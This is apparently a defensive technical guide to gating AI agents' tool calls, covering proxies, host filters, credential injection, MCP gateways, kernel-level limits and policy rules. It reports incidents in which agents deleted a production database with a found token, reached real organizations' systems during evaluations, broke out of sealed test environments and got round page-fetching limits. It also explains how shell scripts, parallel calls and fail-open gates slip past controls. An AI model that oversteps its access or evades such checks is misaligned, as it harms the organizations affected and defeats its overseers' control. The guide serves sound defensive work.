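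An agent that can run commands can also clear the variable that sets the proxy. It might do this as ordinary troubleshooting, to retry a download that failed through the proxy.

The operating system or the surrounding network should therefore block every outbound connection that does not go through the proxy, rather than rely on the environment variable, which only tells programs where the proxy is. On Linux, Anthropic's sandbox runtime, a tool that confines programs without a container, gives each command its own view of the network, in which the proxy is the only route to outside hosts. On macOS, it uses the system's built-in sandbox. The same restriction applies to any program the command starts, and connections that bypass the proxy fail. In a cloud deployment, the operator can get the same result by putting the agent on a private network with no internet gateway and a firewall that allows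 connections only to the proxy.

The restriction also has to cover every tool and stay in force when something breaks. According to Anthropic's documentation in May 2026, Claude Code's sandbox covered terminal commands and the programs they start. Separate permission rules governed the tools for editing files and fetching web pages. If the sandbox could not start, Claude Code showed a warning and ran the commands unconfined, unless the operator had made this a fatal error. Claude could also ask the user for permission to rerun a failed command outside the sandbox, though the operator could forbid this. These defaults are convenient for a developer at the keyboard, but nobody will see the warning if the agent runs overnight.

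A network limit may be missing even when everyone believes it is in force. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems during tests of their hacking ability. The prompts stated that the models were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that neither the company nor the partner that ran the tests knew this until the company reviewed its records in July.

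The false statement in the prompt probably made matters worse, because it gave the models a reason to treat real systems as part of the exercise. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) now advises testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The recommended wording still works as an instruction if the filter fails.

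Anthropic also now runs its cybersecurity tests without internet access by default, so they can reach only the model's API. The API keys stay outside the test environment, and testers must verify the whole configuration before every evaluation. For tests that still need the internet, the company first works out whether it can detect and halt a model that leaves its assigned scope.

In October, Anthropic disclosed less serious problems on real websites. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude submitted a sensitive form when it should not have and, in other cases, got around the limits of its own page-fetching tool. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company had cut live web access for internal evaluations. According to *Anthropic desconecta de internet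 sus evaluaciones de IA* (Europa Press, 2026), the cut will last until the company can guarantee control of its agents.

OpenAI's problem was different, because its models had used a previously unknown software flaw to break out of a test environment that really was sealed. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes new network controls meant to prevent any one compromised program or service from giving access to the internet by itself. Campbell's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (2026) reports that the company went further in October and said it would no longer let its frontier models, the most capable ones, use the internet during training. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes offline environments for both training and evaluation. OpenAI had its strongest models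 attack these environments, and the models found new paths to the internet.

Running an agent offline suits training and testing, where the developer can supply copies of whatever a task needs. An agent that manages somebody's mail or servers has to reach the service it works on, so its operator has to allow that host. The filter's ability to control what the agent does on that host then depends on how much of the activity it can inspect.

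### The PocketOS request at each level

The request that deleted the PocketOS database went to the host `backboard.railway.app`, at the path `/graphql/v2`. The table shows how each kind of control would have treated it.

| Control | What it can read | If Railway's API host is allowed | If the host is not allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No network | Nothing, because no connection opens | Does not apply | Stops the request |
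| Address filter | A numeric address and a port | Lets the request through | Stops it, along with requests to any other site at that address |
| Host filter | `backboard.railway.app` | Lets the request through | Stops it |
| Method-and-path rule | A POST to `/graphql/v2` | Can stop it only by refusing every POST to that path | Stops it |
| Rule that reads the body | `volumeDelete` and the volume's identifier | Can stop it and still allow other operations | Stops it |

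If the filter refused every host the operator had not listed, and Railway's API was not on the list, every control would have prevented the deletion, so the simplest would have been enough. Docker's default policy would have let the request through, because it blocks mainly private addresses and Railway's API is a public service.

If the host was allowed, only a rule that checked the request body could have distinguished the deletion from ordinary work. Railway's API uses GraphQL, in which programs normally send every operation to one address and name the operation in the body. Requests to list the company's services or add a web domain would also have been POSTs to `/graphql/v2`. Many other services distinguish operations by method and path, which a simpler rule can check. For example, a program might delete volume 17 by sending a DELETE request to a path ending in `/volumes/17`. An operator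 should therefore check how a service's API is built before relying on a method-and-path rule.

The host might well have been on the list, because Crane had created the token to manage web domains through Railway's API. A machine that does that work needs access to the host, and a host filter can't allow domain changes while blocking deletions.

A body rule for this API should list the operations that the agent may use, such as adding and removing domains, and refuse the rest. Searching for the word `volumeDelete` would be weaker, because it would miss a request to delete a whole project, which Railway also allows. Even with a list of permitted operations, if the agent's job included deleting old staging volumes, the proxy would need a way to tell them from production volumes.

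Railway also offers a separate host for agents, `mcp.railway.com`, which runs a server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting agents to tools. The server has a fixed set of tools, and the user chooses which workspaces and projects they can reach. An ordinary host filter that allowed this host and refused `backboard.railway.app` would have blocked the PocketOS request and still let the agent work with Railway. Abdelwahab writes that with predefined tools "it's not possible for an agent to go rogue", which is too strong, because the protection depends on what those tools can do and whether the user has given them access to production.

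In the other two cases from 2026, a host filter would also have had to either allow or block all of the agent's access to a service, because Summer Yue's agent read and deleted mail through one service and Chris Boyd's agent sent every message through another.

### Keeping the real key out of the agent's reach

A request-reading proxy can also change a request before sending it on. In credential injection, the agent sends its request without a key, and the proxy checks the request, adds the key and forwards it to the service. Because the agent never has the key, it can't leak it, save it in the wrong file or use it somewhere else. The operator can also replace the key in one place without changing the agents that depend on it.

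For most services, the proxy has to decrypt the traffic before it can add an authentication header to a request. Anthropic's deployment guide describes two ways to avoid that. The harness can send its model requests to the proxy unencrypted over a local connection, and the proxy then adds the key and encrypts them. For other services, the operator can write a tool that runs outside the agent's environment and makes the authenticated request itself.

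Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* gives a working example from the web version of Claude Code. When the agent uploads code, the git program inside the sandbox logs in to a proxy with a limited credential that works only there. The proxy verifies the credential and reads the operation, checking, for instance, that the agent is uploading only to its assigned branch. It then attaches the real token and sends the operation to GitHub.

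The check on the branch matters as much as the hidden token. If PocketOS had moved its Railway token out of the project files and into a proxy that added it to every request for Railway's API, the agent would have found no token to misuse. But it could still have sent `volumeDelete` without a credential, and the proxy would have added one with full authority over the account. Credential injection keeps the key from the agent, but it protects the account only if the key has limited permissions or the proxy also checks whether to allow each request.

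According to Abdelwahab, Railway can limit a token to a single environment of a single project. If the proxy had held a token for staging only, Railway should have refused to delete a production volume, and the proxy would not have needed to interpret the request. The proxy should also remove any credential that the agent finds and supplies itself, which would have kept the token on Crane's machine from reaching Railway.

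This works only for keys that the operator has moved. Anthropic's guide warns that even read-only access to a code directory can expose credentials, and recommends removing the files that contain them or copying in only the source code the agent needs.

### What can still leave through an allowed host

Both Anthropic and Docker state that an agent can send data to any host on its allowlist. The risk is greatest with large sites where anyone can publish. A coding agent often needs github.com to download code, but a host filter that allows the site lets the agent download from and upload to any account there, including an attacker's. A proxy that reads requests can reduce this risk by allowing downloads and blocking uploads, although a request to read a page can still carry a little data.

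The two companies also document a weakness in host filters. The filter relies on the destination name that the program supplies, so in some circumstances a program can give an allowed name and reach a different host. A proxy that decrypts the connection can better detect the mismatch, so Anthropic recommends one to operators who need a stronger guarantee.

Some allowed services can also pass data to hosts that aren't on the operator's list, because they fetch web pages or forward messages on request. The operator can't tell this from the list itself. The best general protection is to keep the list short. Before adding a host, the operator should ask what a hostile user with the agent's credentials could make the service do.

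### What filters cost to run

Lists of allowed hosts need upkeep because a coding agent may need package registries, code hosts, documentation sites and the company's own services, and a new dependency can add another host at any time. Small mistakes are easy to make. In Docker's filter, a rule for `example.com` does not cover `api.example.com`, and a rule for `*.example.com` does not cover `example.com` itself. Docker's documentation includes a sample policy that allows only package sources, with a note that it would cut a coding agent off from its own model. The same documentation uses "allowlist mode" for the setting that allows everything except listed hosts, the reverse of the usual meaning, so an operator who chose it by name could end up with an open network.

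A practical way to build a list of allowed hosts is to start with very few and read the log of refused connections. Docker's log shows the number of requests to each host and the rule that applied. Claude Code's sandbox can instead prompt the user when a command tries to reach a new host. The effort may be worthwhile, because an agent inside firm limits needs less supervision. In Anthropic's internal use, sandboxing reduced the number of permission prompts by 84%.

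Filters also break some programs. A program with certificate pinning accepts only particular certificates for a server, so it rejects the proxy's. Docker lets the operator exempt that server from decryption. The proxy then still checks the host and port, but can't read the request or add a credential. Other programs fail inside a sandbox for unrelated reasons. Docker's command-line program was incompatible with Claude Code's sandbox in May 2026, and Anthropic suggested running it outside. Every exemption weakens the restrictions, so it should be as narrow as the program allows.

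A proxy that decrypts requests can read any passwords, private messages and customer records in them, and if it logs whole requests, the log becomes a second copy of that data. A thief who stole the key that signs the proxy's certificates could also impersonate any website to the machines that trust those certificates. An operator can reduce these risks by decrypting only traffic to hosts for which a rule needs the contents, and by logging the verdict and the name of the operation instead of the full body. On a shared laptop, only the agent's container should trust the proxy's certificate, so that the proxy can't read the owner's browsing.

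Tools that run outside the operator's network are the hardest for network filters to control. When an agent uses Railway's MCP server, its machine connects only to `mcp.railway.com`, and Railway's computers carry out the action. A proxy on the agent's side could decrypt the call and read the tool's name and arguments, but it can't monitor what the tool does next. Some model providers can also call hosted tools from their own servers. That traffic never crosses the operator's network, so a filter there can't stop it.

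## Choosing where to intercept a tool call

A tool-call gate can check only the calls that reach it. An operator can put one inside the harness, in a gateway that relays calls between the agent and its tools, or in the service that carries out the action. The harness has the most information about the task, but it can't monitor everything a command does after the command starts. The service receives every request that could change its records, but it usually lacks information about why the agent sent the request.

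### Harness, gateway or service

A gate in the harness can base its decision on the whole session, including what the user asked for. Whoever configures the harness controls the gate. On a developer's laptop, that may include the agent, if it can edit the settings file. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) therefore requires a policy that the agent cannot modify, select, forge or bypass.

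Many gateways work with MCP, the tool-connection standard that Railway's agent server uses. Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* (2025) reports more than 10,000 active public MCP servers at the time the company handed the standard over to a foundation. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) describes a host, the application the user runs, which contains clients that connect to servers. To call a tool, a client sends a server a `tools/call` request with the tool's name and arguments. A gateway receives this request in the server's place and either forwards it to the real server or refuses it. One gateway can apply the same policy to many agents without changing them.

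The July release of the standard requires clients to repeat the method and the tool's name in the HTTP headers, so a gateway can allow or refuse a call without reading the message body (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Using only these headers, the gateway can refuse a tool named `delete_volume`, but it can't allow the tool for staging and refuse it for production, because the volume's identifier is in the arguments. MCP servers can also label their tools as read-only or destructive. In a post on these labels, Model Context Protocol (2026) warns that they are only hints, since a server can label a tool read-only and delete files anyway.

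An agent may also be able to bypass the gateway by contacting a tool server directly. Removing a tool from the agent's list doesn't prevent this if the tool still accepts calls. In *Mandato* (2026), the tool servers accept connections only from the gateway's cryptographic identity, so an agent can't open a session with one directly. An operator can set this up only for servers whose login rules they control.

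| Place | What it can read | Who controls it | What never reaches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness | The tool's name, the arguments and the session so far | Whoever configures the harness | What a program does after the harness has started it |
| Gateway | The calls it relays and their results | Usually the company that runs the agents | Built-in tools, local tool servers and direct connections, unless the operator reroutes or blocks them |
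| Called service | The request, the credential and its own records | The service's owner, who may offer customers some settings | Anything the agent does on its own machine or on other services |

Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari (2026), in *guardscope*, measured how much a control can miss. They listed 15 routes by which an agent's action can take effect and compared eight arrangements, from no control to a control in the kernel, the core of the operating system. They replayed 15 fixed actions without a language model and compared each control's log with an independent record from the kernel. With both a permission check in the harness and a gateway, seven tool-server calls were checked. The other eight actions, which included file writes, new processes and direct network connections, took effect unchecked in every run. The gateway gave the operator more information about calls that the harness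 already covered, but covered no additional routes.

The replayed actions used only four of the 15 routes, and the results for the others come from analyzing the designs. At least one of those results is doubtful. Toyoda and colleagues give Claude Code's file tools as an example of a route that harness checks miss, but Anthropic's documentation describes permission rules that apply to those tools before they run. An operator should test the routes in their own harness instead of relying on a general list.

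### From intercepted call to audit record in AEGIS

Yuan, Su and Zhao (2026), in *AEGIS*, describe an open-source system that intercepts calls inside the agent's program but judges them on a separate server. A call goes through these steps:

1. The operator adds two lines to the agent's program, which modify the library it uses to communicate with the model. When a reply contains a tool call, the modified library holds it and sends the tool's name and arguments to the AEGIS server.
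2. The server collects every piece of text in the arguments, down to 32 levels of nesting and up to 10,000 pieces. If the arguments exceed either limit, it marks the call as suspicious, so an attacker can't hide a command by burying it deeper.
3. It compares the text with 22 patterns in seven categories, including database attacks, paths to sensitive files and personal data. The content of the arguments takes priority over the tool's name, so a harmless name doesn't excuse a dangerous argument.
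4. It tests the call against the operator's policies. One sample policy refuses any database query that contains DELETE, DROP or one of five other words for changing data.
5. It returns a verdict. A policy violation means "block". Without one, a high-risk call becomes "pending" and any other call is allowed. While a call is pending, the agent stops completely and the library checks for a reviewer's decision every two seconds, for up to five minutes.
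6. It records the call and the verdict in an audit log.

In one example, an injected instruction leads an agent to write the query `SELECT * FROM users; DROP TABLE audit_log; --`, which would read one table and delete another. The server blocks it in 6.2 milliseconds. In another example, the command `kubectl delete pod api-server-7b`, which would remove a running program from a server cluster, waits for a person to decide whether it runs.

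The audit log is a hash chain. A hash is a short fingerprint of some data, and each record's hash also covers the hash of the record before it:

hₙ = SHA-256(dataₙ ‖ hₙ₋₁)

Here ‖ joins the two items. If someone later edits a record, its hash no longer matches, and neither does any hash after it. The server also signs each record. The chain shows whether anyone has altered the recorded calls, but it can't reveal a call that never entered the log.

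AEGIS blocked all 48 attacks that Yuan and colleagues tested it on. It also stopped 6 of 500 harmless calls, a false-positive rate of 1.2%. All six were database queries containing "or" conditions, which resemble a common attack. Over 1,000 calls, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of delays were under about 23 milliseconds. A model typically needs at least a second to reply, so users would not notice the delay.

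The delay is the most useful of these results, because it shows that checking every call is practical. The perfect score is less informative, because the 48 attacks came from documented techniques, which the patterns are designed to match, and few of the harms in the 2026 cases involved text of that kind. One pattern matches curl followed by a web address, so AEGIS would probably have flagged the PocketOS command, but it would have flagged a harmless curl command too. A message to the wrong contact matches no pattern. AEGIS also limits each agent to 100 requests a minute, but Chris Boyd's agent could still have sent 500 messages in five minutes under that limit. The sample database policy, as printed, matches only capital letters, but databases accept either case, so `delete from customers` would pass it.

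AEGIS does not cover calls made outside the modified library. If the agent runs a script that contacts a database directly, the server receives only the command that started the script.

### Allow, ask or deny

The Agentao harness also has three outcomes, but it reaches them mainly through an ordered list of rules. According to *Agentao*, it first denies anything on a fixed list of unsafe actions, then denies any change if the session is read-only. Next, it applies prohibitions for the current run, which a broader permission later in the list cannot override. It then follows the operator's first matching rule or, if there is none, the defaults for the chosen mode. If nothing matches, the harness asks for confirmation when the tool is marked as needing it and otherwise allows the call.

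AEGIS holds a call for human approval when its text looks risky. Agentao lets the operator require confirmation for every call to a tool, whatever its arguments contain. This suits actions such as sending mail, where a harmful call can look ordinary. When Agentao denies a call, it also tells the model not to attempt the same thing by other means. The model may ignore that instruction, so the other routes still need their own checks.

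The "ask" outcome needs someone to answer. For a job that runs at night, the operator has to decide beforehand which calls to allow, and the run should fail visibly if it needs any others. While one call waits for approval, the agent's other actions must wait too. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) found that in all five tested agent frameworks that offer approval before execution, a parallel action could take effect during the wait. In Agentao's published procedure, the harness gets a decision on every call in a batch before it runs any of them, which should prevent this.

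In one of their examples, a support agent is allowed to send a reply to a customer only if its confidence is at least 0.9. This gate still depends on the model, because the confidence is an argument that the model writes. An overconfident model would pass the gate by reporting a high number. A rule based on the type of ticket or the customer's account, which the harness can look up, would be harder to satisfy by mistake.

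### One tool that can do anything

A gate works best when each tool does one thing. The shell is a single tool whose argument can request almost any action on the machine, so approving it does not limit the agent to a particular action.

A rule that checks only the text of a shell command can miss what the command does. Suppose a rule blocks any shell command containing `volumeDelete`. The agent can use its file-editing tool to write a script, `cleanup.py`, that sends the deletion request, and then run `python cleanup.py`, which doesn't contain the forbidden word. A rule on file contents might catch the script, unless it builds the word from two halves or downloads it. The agent may do this without trying to evade the rule, because writing a script is an ordinary way to do a repetitive job. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a milder example, in which a rule against committing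 code before running the tests would miss a commit inside an earlier script.

The shell can also bypass the permission checks on other tools. In one mode of Claude Code's sandbox, shell commands can change files inside the permitted folders without a permission prompt, even where the file-editing tool would require one.

A key on disk makes this worse, because the shell can use it to reach a service for which the operator may have provided a carefully limited tool. At PocketOS, the agent needed only curl and the token it found. By default, Claude Code's sandbox confines changes to the project folder but lets commands read nearly the whole computer, so they can still find keys there. The operator can block reading from the home folder and then allow it again for the project folder, though a key inside the project stays readable.

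The simplest remedy is to replace the shell with narrow tools. An agent that manages web domains could have separate tools to list, add and remove domains, each holding its credential where the agent can't read it. Railway's MCP server works in a similar way. The user signs in through a browser and, as Abdelwahab writes, no token stays on disk. Narrow tools suit office and support agents well. A coding agent usually needs a shell, so its operator should remove every key the task doesn't require and use the operating system to restrict the processes the shell starts.

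Such a limit has to cover child processes, the programs that a program starts. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) describes one way to track them. The kernel keeps a list of process numbers, starting with the agent's own. When a listed process starts another, the kernel adds the new one before it runs its first instruction. A check can then apply to every process on the list, no matter how many scripts separate that process from the agent.

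ActPlane uses this approach to enforce rules about actions. One rule stops `git commit` unless the tests have passed, whether the agent types the command or a script issues it. However, a different program that does the same job as git would not match the rule. On a set of tasks based on real projects' rules, ActPlane resolved 2.0 to 3.2 times as many violations as the alternatives, which included text rules on tool calls. It slowed agents' work by 1.9%.

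The kernel can record that a process opened a file or connected to an address, but not which tool call or user request led to it. If a script encrypts its request to Railway, a kernel check like this one can't tell a deletion from a domain change, though a proxy that reads requests could. Coverage also depends on which events the product monitors. When Toyoda and colleagues ran their 15 actions against ActPlane, it checked seven and missed the other eight, including all the tool-server calls. Kernel limits therefore work better alongside a gate in the harness than in place of one.

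### What Railway changed after the deletion

A control in the called service applies to the script, the curl command and the narrow tool, because all of them have to send the service a request. The service can also check its own records to see whether a volume belongs to production. But Railway's API could not determine whether an agent or a deployment script had sent the request.

A token's scope, the set of things it gives access to, limits the damage whoever is calling. Railway offers four kinds of access. An account token, like the one at PocketOS, reaches everything in every workspace the user belongs to. A workspace token covers one workspace, and a project token covers one project or a single environment within it. OAuth lets an outside application act for a user with only the permissions the user has granted.

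According to its *Changelog #0288*, Railway extended its 48-hour undo to API deletions, which limits the damage when a request succeeds. It also delayed the deletion of backups. Neither change requires anyone to recognize the call as dangerous.

Staged changes add a review before the action. In Railway's dashboard, edits to a project collect in a list that the user can inspect, and they take effect only when the user deploys them. Railway's own agent stages all its destructive operations this way. The PocketOS agent bypassed the review by calling an older part of the API that ran deletions directly, so a service needs the same protection everywhere it accepts destructive operations. An operator should also check whether the agent's token can deploy staged changes, since that would let the agent approve its own changes.

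The operator can use only the controls that the service provides. Railway's Guardrails feature lets administrators switch off certain actions for other team members. When Abdelwahab wrote, it had two policies, both about exposing services to the public internet, and neither would have prevented a deletion. The latest MCP release also lets services answer a call with a request for confirmation. The client then repeats the call with the user's answer attached, but the service has to rely on the harness to ask a person.

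### Harms that undo does not repair

Soft delete makes data recoverable but doesn't prevent an outage. If an agent deleted a production database under the new rules, the rental offices would still be without their bookings until someone noticed and restored it. If the deletion happened at the start of a long weekend, the 48-hour recovery window could also close before anyone noticed.

Other actions can't be usefully undone. Khan defines the commit point as the moment after which a tool can no longer revoke an action by itself, such as when it hands off an email for delivery or captures a payment. A refund can return the money, but it is a second transaction that may need someone else's cooperation. Deleting a message from the sender's phone doesn't make the recipient forget it, and removing a page that exposed a password doesn't make the password secret again. The owner can replace the password,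 but can't recover whatever someone copied in the meantime.

For these actions, the delay has to come before the commit point. A mail tool can save a draft or hold each message in an outbox for ten minutes, which gives the user a window similar to Railway's 48 hours. If the message can't wait, a gate has to allow or block it correctly the first time.

### Finding every route to an effect

An operator who has put a gate on one tool should look for other ways the agent could cause the same effect. These are easier to find by starting at the service and working back toward the agent.

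1. Describe the effect as a change in the world, such as "a production volume no longer exists". "The agent calls the delete tool" is too narrow, because it names only one route.
2. List every request that would cause it. On Railway, deleting the whole project also removes its volumes. Overwriting the data may be just as harmful as deleting it.
3. List every credential that the service would accept for those requests. Then search for them from the agent's own user account, in files, environment variables, saved command-line logins and open browser sessions.
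4. List everything that could send such a request for the agent. Besides tool servers and the shell, the *guardscope* list includes tools that call other tools, sub-agents, background processes that outlive the call, scheduled jobs, and local helper programs that pass requests on. Access to Docker's control socket belongs here too, because it can give a program control of the whole machine.
5. For each route, write down what each gate would receive. The table below does this for the PocketOS deletion.
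6. Close the routes that the task doesn't need by removing the credential, the tool or the connection. If several routes remain, put the check where they meet, which is usually the service.
7. Try each remaining route on a disposable test object, and confirm the result in the service's records instead of the gate's own log. Repeat the search whenever the agent gets a new tool, plugin or key.

| Route to deleting a production volume | What a harness gate receives | What an MCP gateway receives | What Railway receives |
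|---|---|---|---|
| A deletion tool on an MCP server | The tool's name and the volume | The same | A deletion request |
| A curl command in the shell | The full command | Nothing | A deletion request |
| A script that the agent wrote earlier | The command that starts the script | Nothing | A deletion request |
| A scheduled job | The command that creates the job, but not the later run | Nothing | A deletion request, perhaps hours later |
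| A change to the company's deployment scripts | The file edit and the upload | Nothing, unless the upload uses an MCP tool | A deletion request with the deployment system's own token |

The last route is easy to overlook because the agent never handles a Railway credential. Removing keys from the agent's machine would not close this route, and Railway would receive the request from a system it has good reason to trust. The operator could require a person to review changes to those scripts, or give the deployment system a token that can't delete volumes.

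## Writing rules that judge a single call

A gate on the right route still needs rules for which calls to refuse. The simplest rules judge each call separately, using the tool's name, the arguments and the current state, which is the set of records the call would use or change, such as a list of storage volumes or a customer's booking. If an operator has several rules, the harness checks them in order. The first rule that rejects the call stops it and supplies the reason. If none rejects it, the call runs unchanged.

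### A rule for deletions and a rule for recipients

The identifier in the PocketOS request did not reveal that the volume belonged to production, so a deletion rule has to look the volume up:

```
check delete_volume(volume_id):
    volume = look up volume_id in the hosting service's records
    if there is no such volume:
        reject "No volume has this identifier."
    if volume.environment is not "staging":
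        reject "This volume is not in staging. Stop and tell the user."
    allow
```

Suppose the records list volume 91be04aa under staging and volume 3d2c42fb under production. A call to delete 91be04aa passes both tests, so the tool runs. A call to delete 3d2c42fb fails the second test, and the agent receives the message instead of a result.

A rule for message recipients can compare every address with a list that the user keeps where the agent can't edit it:

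```
check send_message(to, cc, bcc, text):
    for each address in to, cc and bcc:
        if address is not in approved_recipients:
            reject "{address} is not approved. Ask the user first."
    allow
```

If Chris Boyd had approved only himself and his wife as recipients, the rule would allow a message to both of them but reject one to his wife that copied a plumber, because one unapproved address blocks the whole call. The rule would still have allowed all 500 messages to the household. Stopping those takes a rule that counts calls, which the next section covers.

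A small mismatch between a rule and a tool can disable the rule. In tests of *NOMOS*, a system that turns written policies into gates, one recipient rule read an argument called `recipient`, but the email tool named it `recipients`, so the rule had nothing to check and never refused a call. The same kind of mismatch in the tools for Slack, a workplace messaging service, let 15 of 105 attacks succeed. Running one forbidden call through each rule, as above, would reveal this mistake.

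### When no rule matches or the gate fails

An operator also has to decide what happens to a call that no rule mentions. Under default allow, the call runs. *Lesson 5*, a tutorial for the agent-building kit Strands Agents, uses this default for its hooks. Hooks are checks that the harness runs automatically at set points. The tutorial warns that its hooks block only the calls they check and that other tools need their own hooks.

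Under default deny, a call runs only if a rule permits it. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that may read 20 recent emails and send Slack messages to a user called alice. One email contains an instruction to forward the inbox to an attacker. No rule mentions the `send_email` tool, so the gate blocks the call even though nobody foresaw this attack.

Under default allow, a forgotten rule leaves a gap that the operator may discover only after an incident. Under default deny, it blocks legitimate work, which people usually notice sooner. A reasonable compromise is to allow harmless lookups by default and require a rule for anything that changes data or sends it out. Shi and colleagues did something similar in one test, always allowing non-sensitive read-only tools.

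The same choice arises inside a rule when a fact is missing. If a volume has no label, the rule "delete only if the volume is in staging" blocks its deletion, but "do not delete if the volume is in production" allows it. The compiler in *NOMOS* therefore prefers the first form for rules about confirmation and authorization.

The gate can also crash. In the experiments for their paper *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu made the gates fail open so that a bug in a gate would not block legitimate work. If a gate raises an error, the harness records it and runs the call. Claude Code's hooks have had a similar default. According to Anthropic's 2025 documentation, a hook blocks a call by exiting with code 2, while any other error code lets the call continue. A Python script normally exits with code 1 when it crashes, so a typo in the script could disable the check. Recent versions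 let the operator make a failed hook block the call instead.

*Think Before You Act* (2026) describes a gate that sends a rejected change back to the agent at most twice and then runs the next proposal unchecked, so that it can't block the agent forever. An agent that proposes the same forbidden deletion three times will therefore carry it out.

The gate should fail closed for actions the user can't undo, meaning it blocks the call whenever it can't determine whether the call is allowed. An operator can test this by deliberately crashing the gate and then trying a forbidden call on a disposable object.

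### What to tell the agent after a refusal

The content of a refusal matters because the agent uses it to plan its next step. *VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) used Agent Security Bench, a set of attacks on agents doing ordinary tasks, to compare several responses to a forbidden call.

| Response to a forbidden call | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| End the whole task | 0% | 0% |
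| Block the tool call and return nothing | 0% | 44.6% |
| Explain the violation and ask for a new plan, without blocking | 11.9% | 62.1% |
| Block the tool call, explain and ask for a new plan | 0% | 63.3% |

Blocking the call prevented the attacks, and explaining the refusal let the agent finish more of its work.

The best wording for a block message depends on why the agent made the call. Progent's standard message gives the reason for the block and adds "Please try other tools or arguments". This suits an agent that has followed an injected instruction, because the user's real task still needs doing. But it encourages an overeager agent that wants to delete a volume to find another way to delete it. The deletion rule above therefore tells the agent to stop and inform the user.

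In one *NOMOS* test run, the gate blocked the agent from deleting file 11, which the user had asked it to delete, so the agent deleted file 1 instead. The gate allowed this because the user's message contained the number 1, though only as the number of a list item.

### Four gates in an airline's customer service

Reddy and colleagues measured how much rules of this kind help. They used the airline part of τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers under a written policy and is graded on the final state of the booking database. Their main agent ran gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model.

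The airline's tools allow actions that its policy forbids. The cancellation tool, for example, checks that a booking exists and then cancels it, even if the policy rules out cancellation because of the fare, the timing or a flight already taken. In 78% of the failures, the database was wrong but no tool had returned an error, so neither the agent nor an operator reading the log would have had a clear sign of trouble.

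They added four gates and counted a refusal as correct if the benchmark's reference solution did not include the refused call.

| Gate | Calls it refuses | Correct refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | Cancelling a booking that the policy protects from cancellation | 161 of 161 |
| Passenger count | Changing the number of passengers on a booking | 9 of 9 |
| Read before write | Changing a record that the agent has not read in this session | 70 of 90 |
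| Baggage | Removing bags, or charging the wrong price for them | 2 of 42 |

With the gates, the agent's success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0% over 250 runs. A replication with 750 new runs in each condition found almost the same gain, from 30.8% to 43.1%. The agent also became more consistent, completing 26.0% of tasks in all five attempts, up from 8.0%.

Most of the gain came from the 26 tasks in which at least one gate fired. Success in those tasks rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. In the other 24, it rose from 46.7% to 51.7%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

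Most of the improvement came from the cancellation gate. All of its refusals were correct, compared with only 5% of the baggage gate's. When Reddy and colleagues removed gates one at a time from a larger set of five, only removing the cancellation gate lowered the success rate. Even a gate that is always right may add little if the agent can't complete the task after a refusal. In one task, the agent kept getting the same refusal and failed all five attempts.

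In another task, the customer lies to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. Gated agents handled this correctly in all 16 attempts, while agents without gates succeeded at most once in 16. The lie doesn't affect the gate because the gate takes the facts from the booking record, not from the customer.

Gates didn't help in two further tests. The benchmark's retail tools already check the relevant rules and return an error, without changing anything, when a call breaks one. On eight retail tasks, success went from 62.5% without gates to 57.8% with them, a difference that may be chance. Much of the drop came from a bug that made a gate refuse calls the agent had already corrected. An operator who controls a tool's code can therefore put the rule in the tool instead of a gate. On the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a general test of tool use, a gate never fired in 200 tasks, and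 success was 52.5% without it and 51.0% with it.

The evidence that gates help a stronger model is weaker. With gates, the success rate of gpt-5.2, which is no longer among OpenAI's newest models, rose from 61.2% to 71.6%. But the test had five runs per task and was not replicated, and the gain could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4 to 20.8 percentage points. The model still attempted forbidden changes, and gates fired in 43 of its 250 runs. In three tasks, the gates fired but success fell.

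Reddy and colleagues used the same 50 tasks in every run, so their replication does not show that the rules would work equally well on new tasks. They also did not test whether stating the four rules more forcefully in the prompt would have produced part of the gain. Stronger wording would probably not have helped with the dishonest customer, because the agent was wrong about the facts of the booking, not the policy.

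### Rules that people write

Some systems provide a small language for rules, so that the operator doesn't have to build each check into the harness. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, give this rule for an agent that can transfer money:

```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
check !is_to_family_member
enforce user_inspection
end
```

The exclamation mark means "not", so the rule triggers a user inspection for any transfer to someone outside the family. Other rules can stop the agent, run a prepared action or have the model reconsider. Rules in this language are easy to read, but someone still has to write the function `is_to_family_member` and keep its list of relatives up to date.

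Hand-written AgentSpec rules caught over 90% of the unsafe programs in tests on an agent that writes and runs code. For a simulated household robot, they prevented every hazardous action in ten categories, but the robot's success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. Checking a rule's conditions took less than three milliseconds on average. The rules covered the same types of danger as the tests, so they would probably miss new types more often.

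Wang and colleagues also had OpenAI's o1 model write the rules, which caught 87% of the risky code. For the robot, about 96% of the actions the rules stopped were hazardous, but they caught only 71% of the hazards. Some rules covered only the files named in the examples. Another rule was too broad. Because pouring water on a laptop is dangerous, it banned all pouring, so the robot couldn't water plants.

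Progent's rules can allow or forbid a tool depending on its arguments, and the gate checks prohibitions first. People can write them, but a model can also write a policy for each task from the user's request, before the agent has read any outside text. As the agent learns more, the model proposes changes. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, a new policy P′ takes effect automatically only when

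A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

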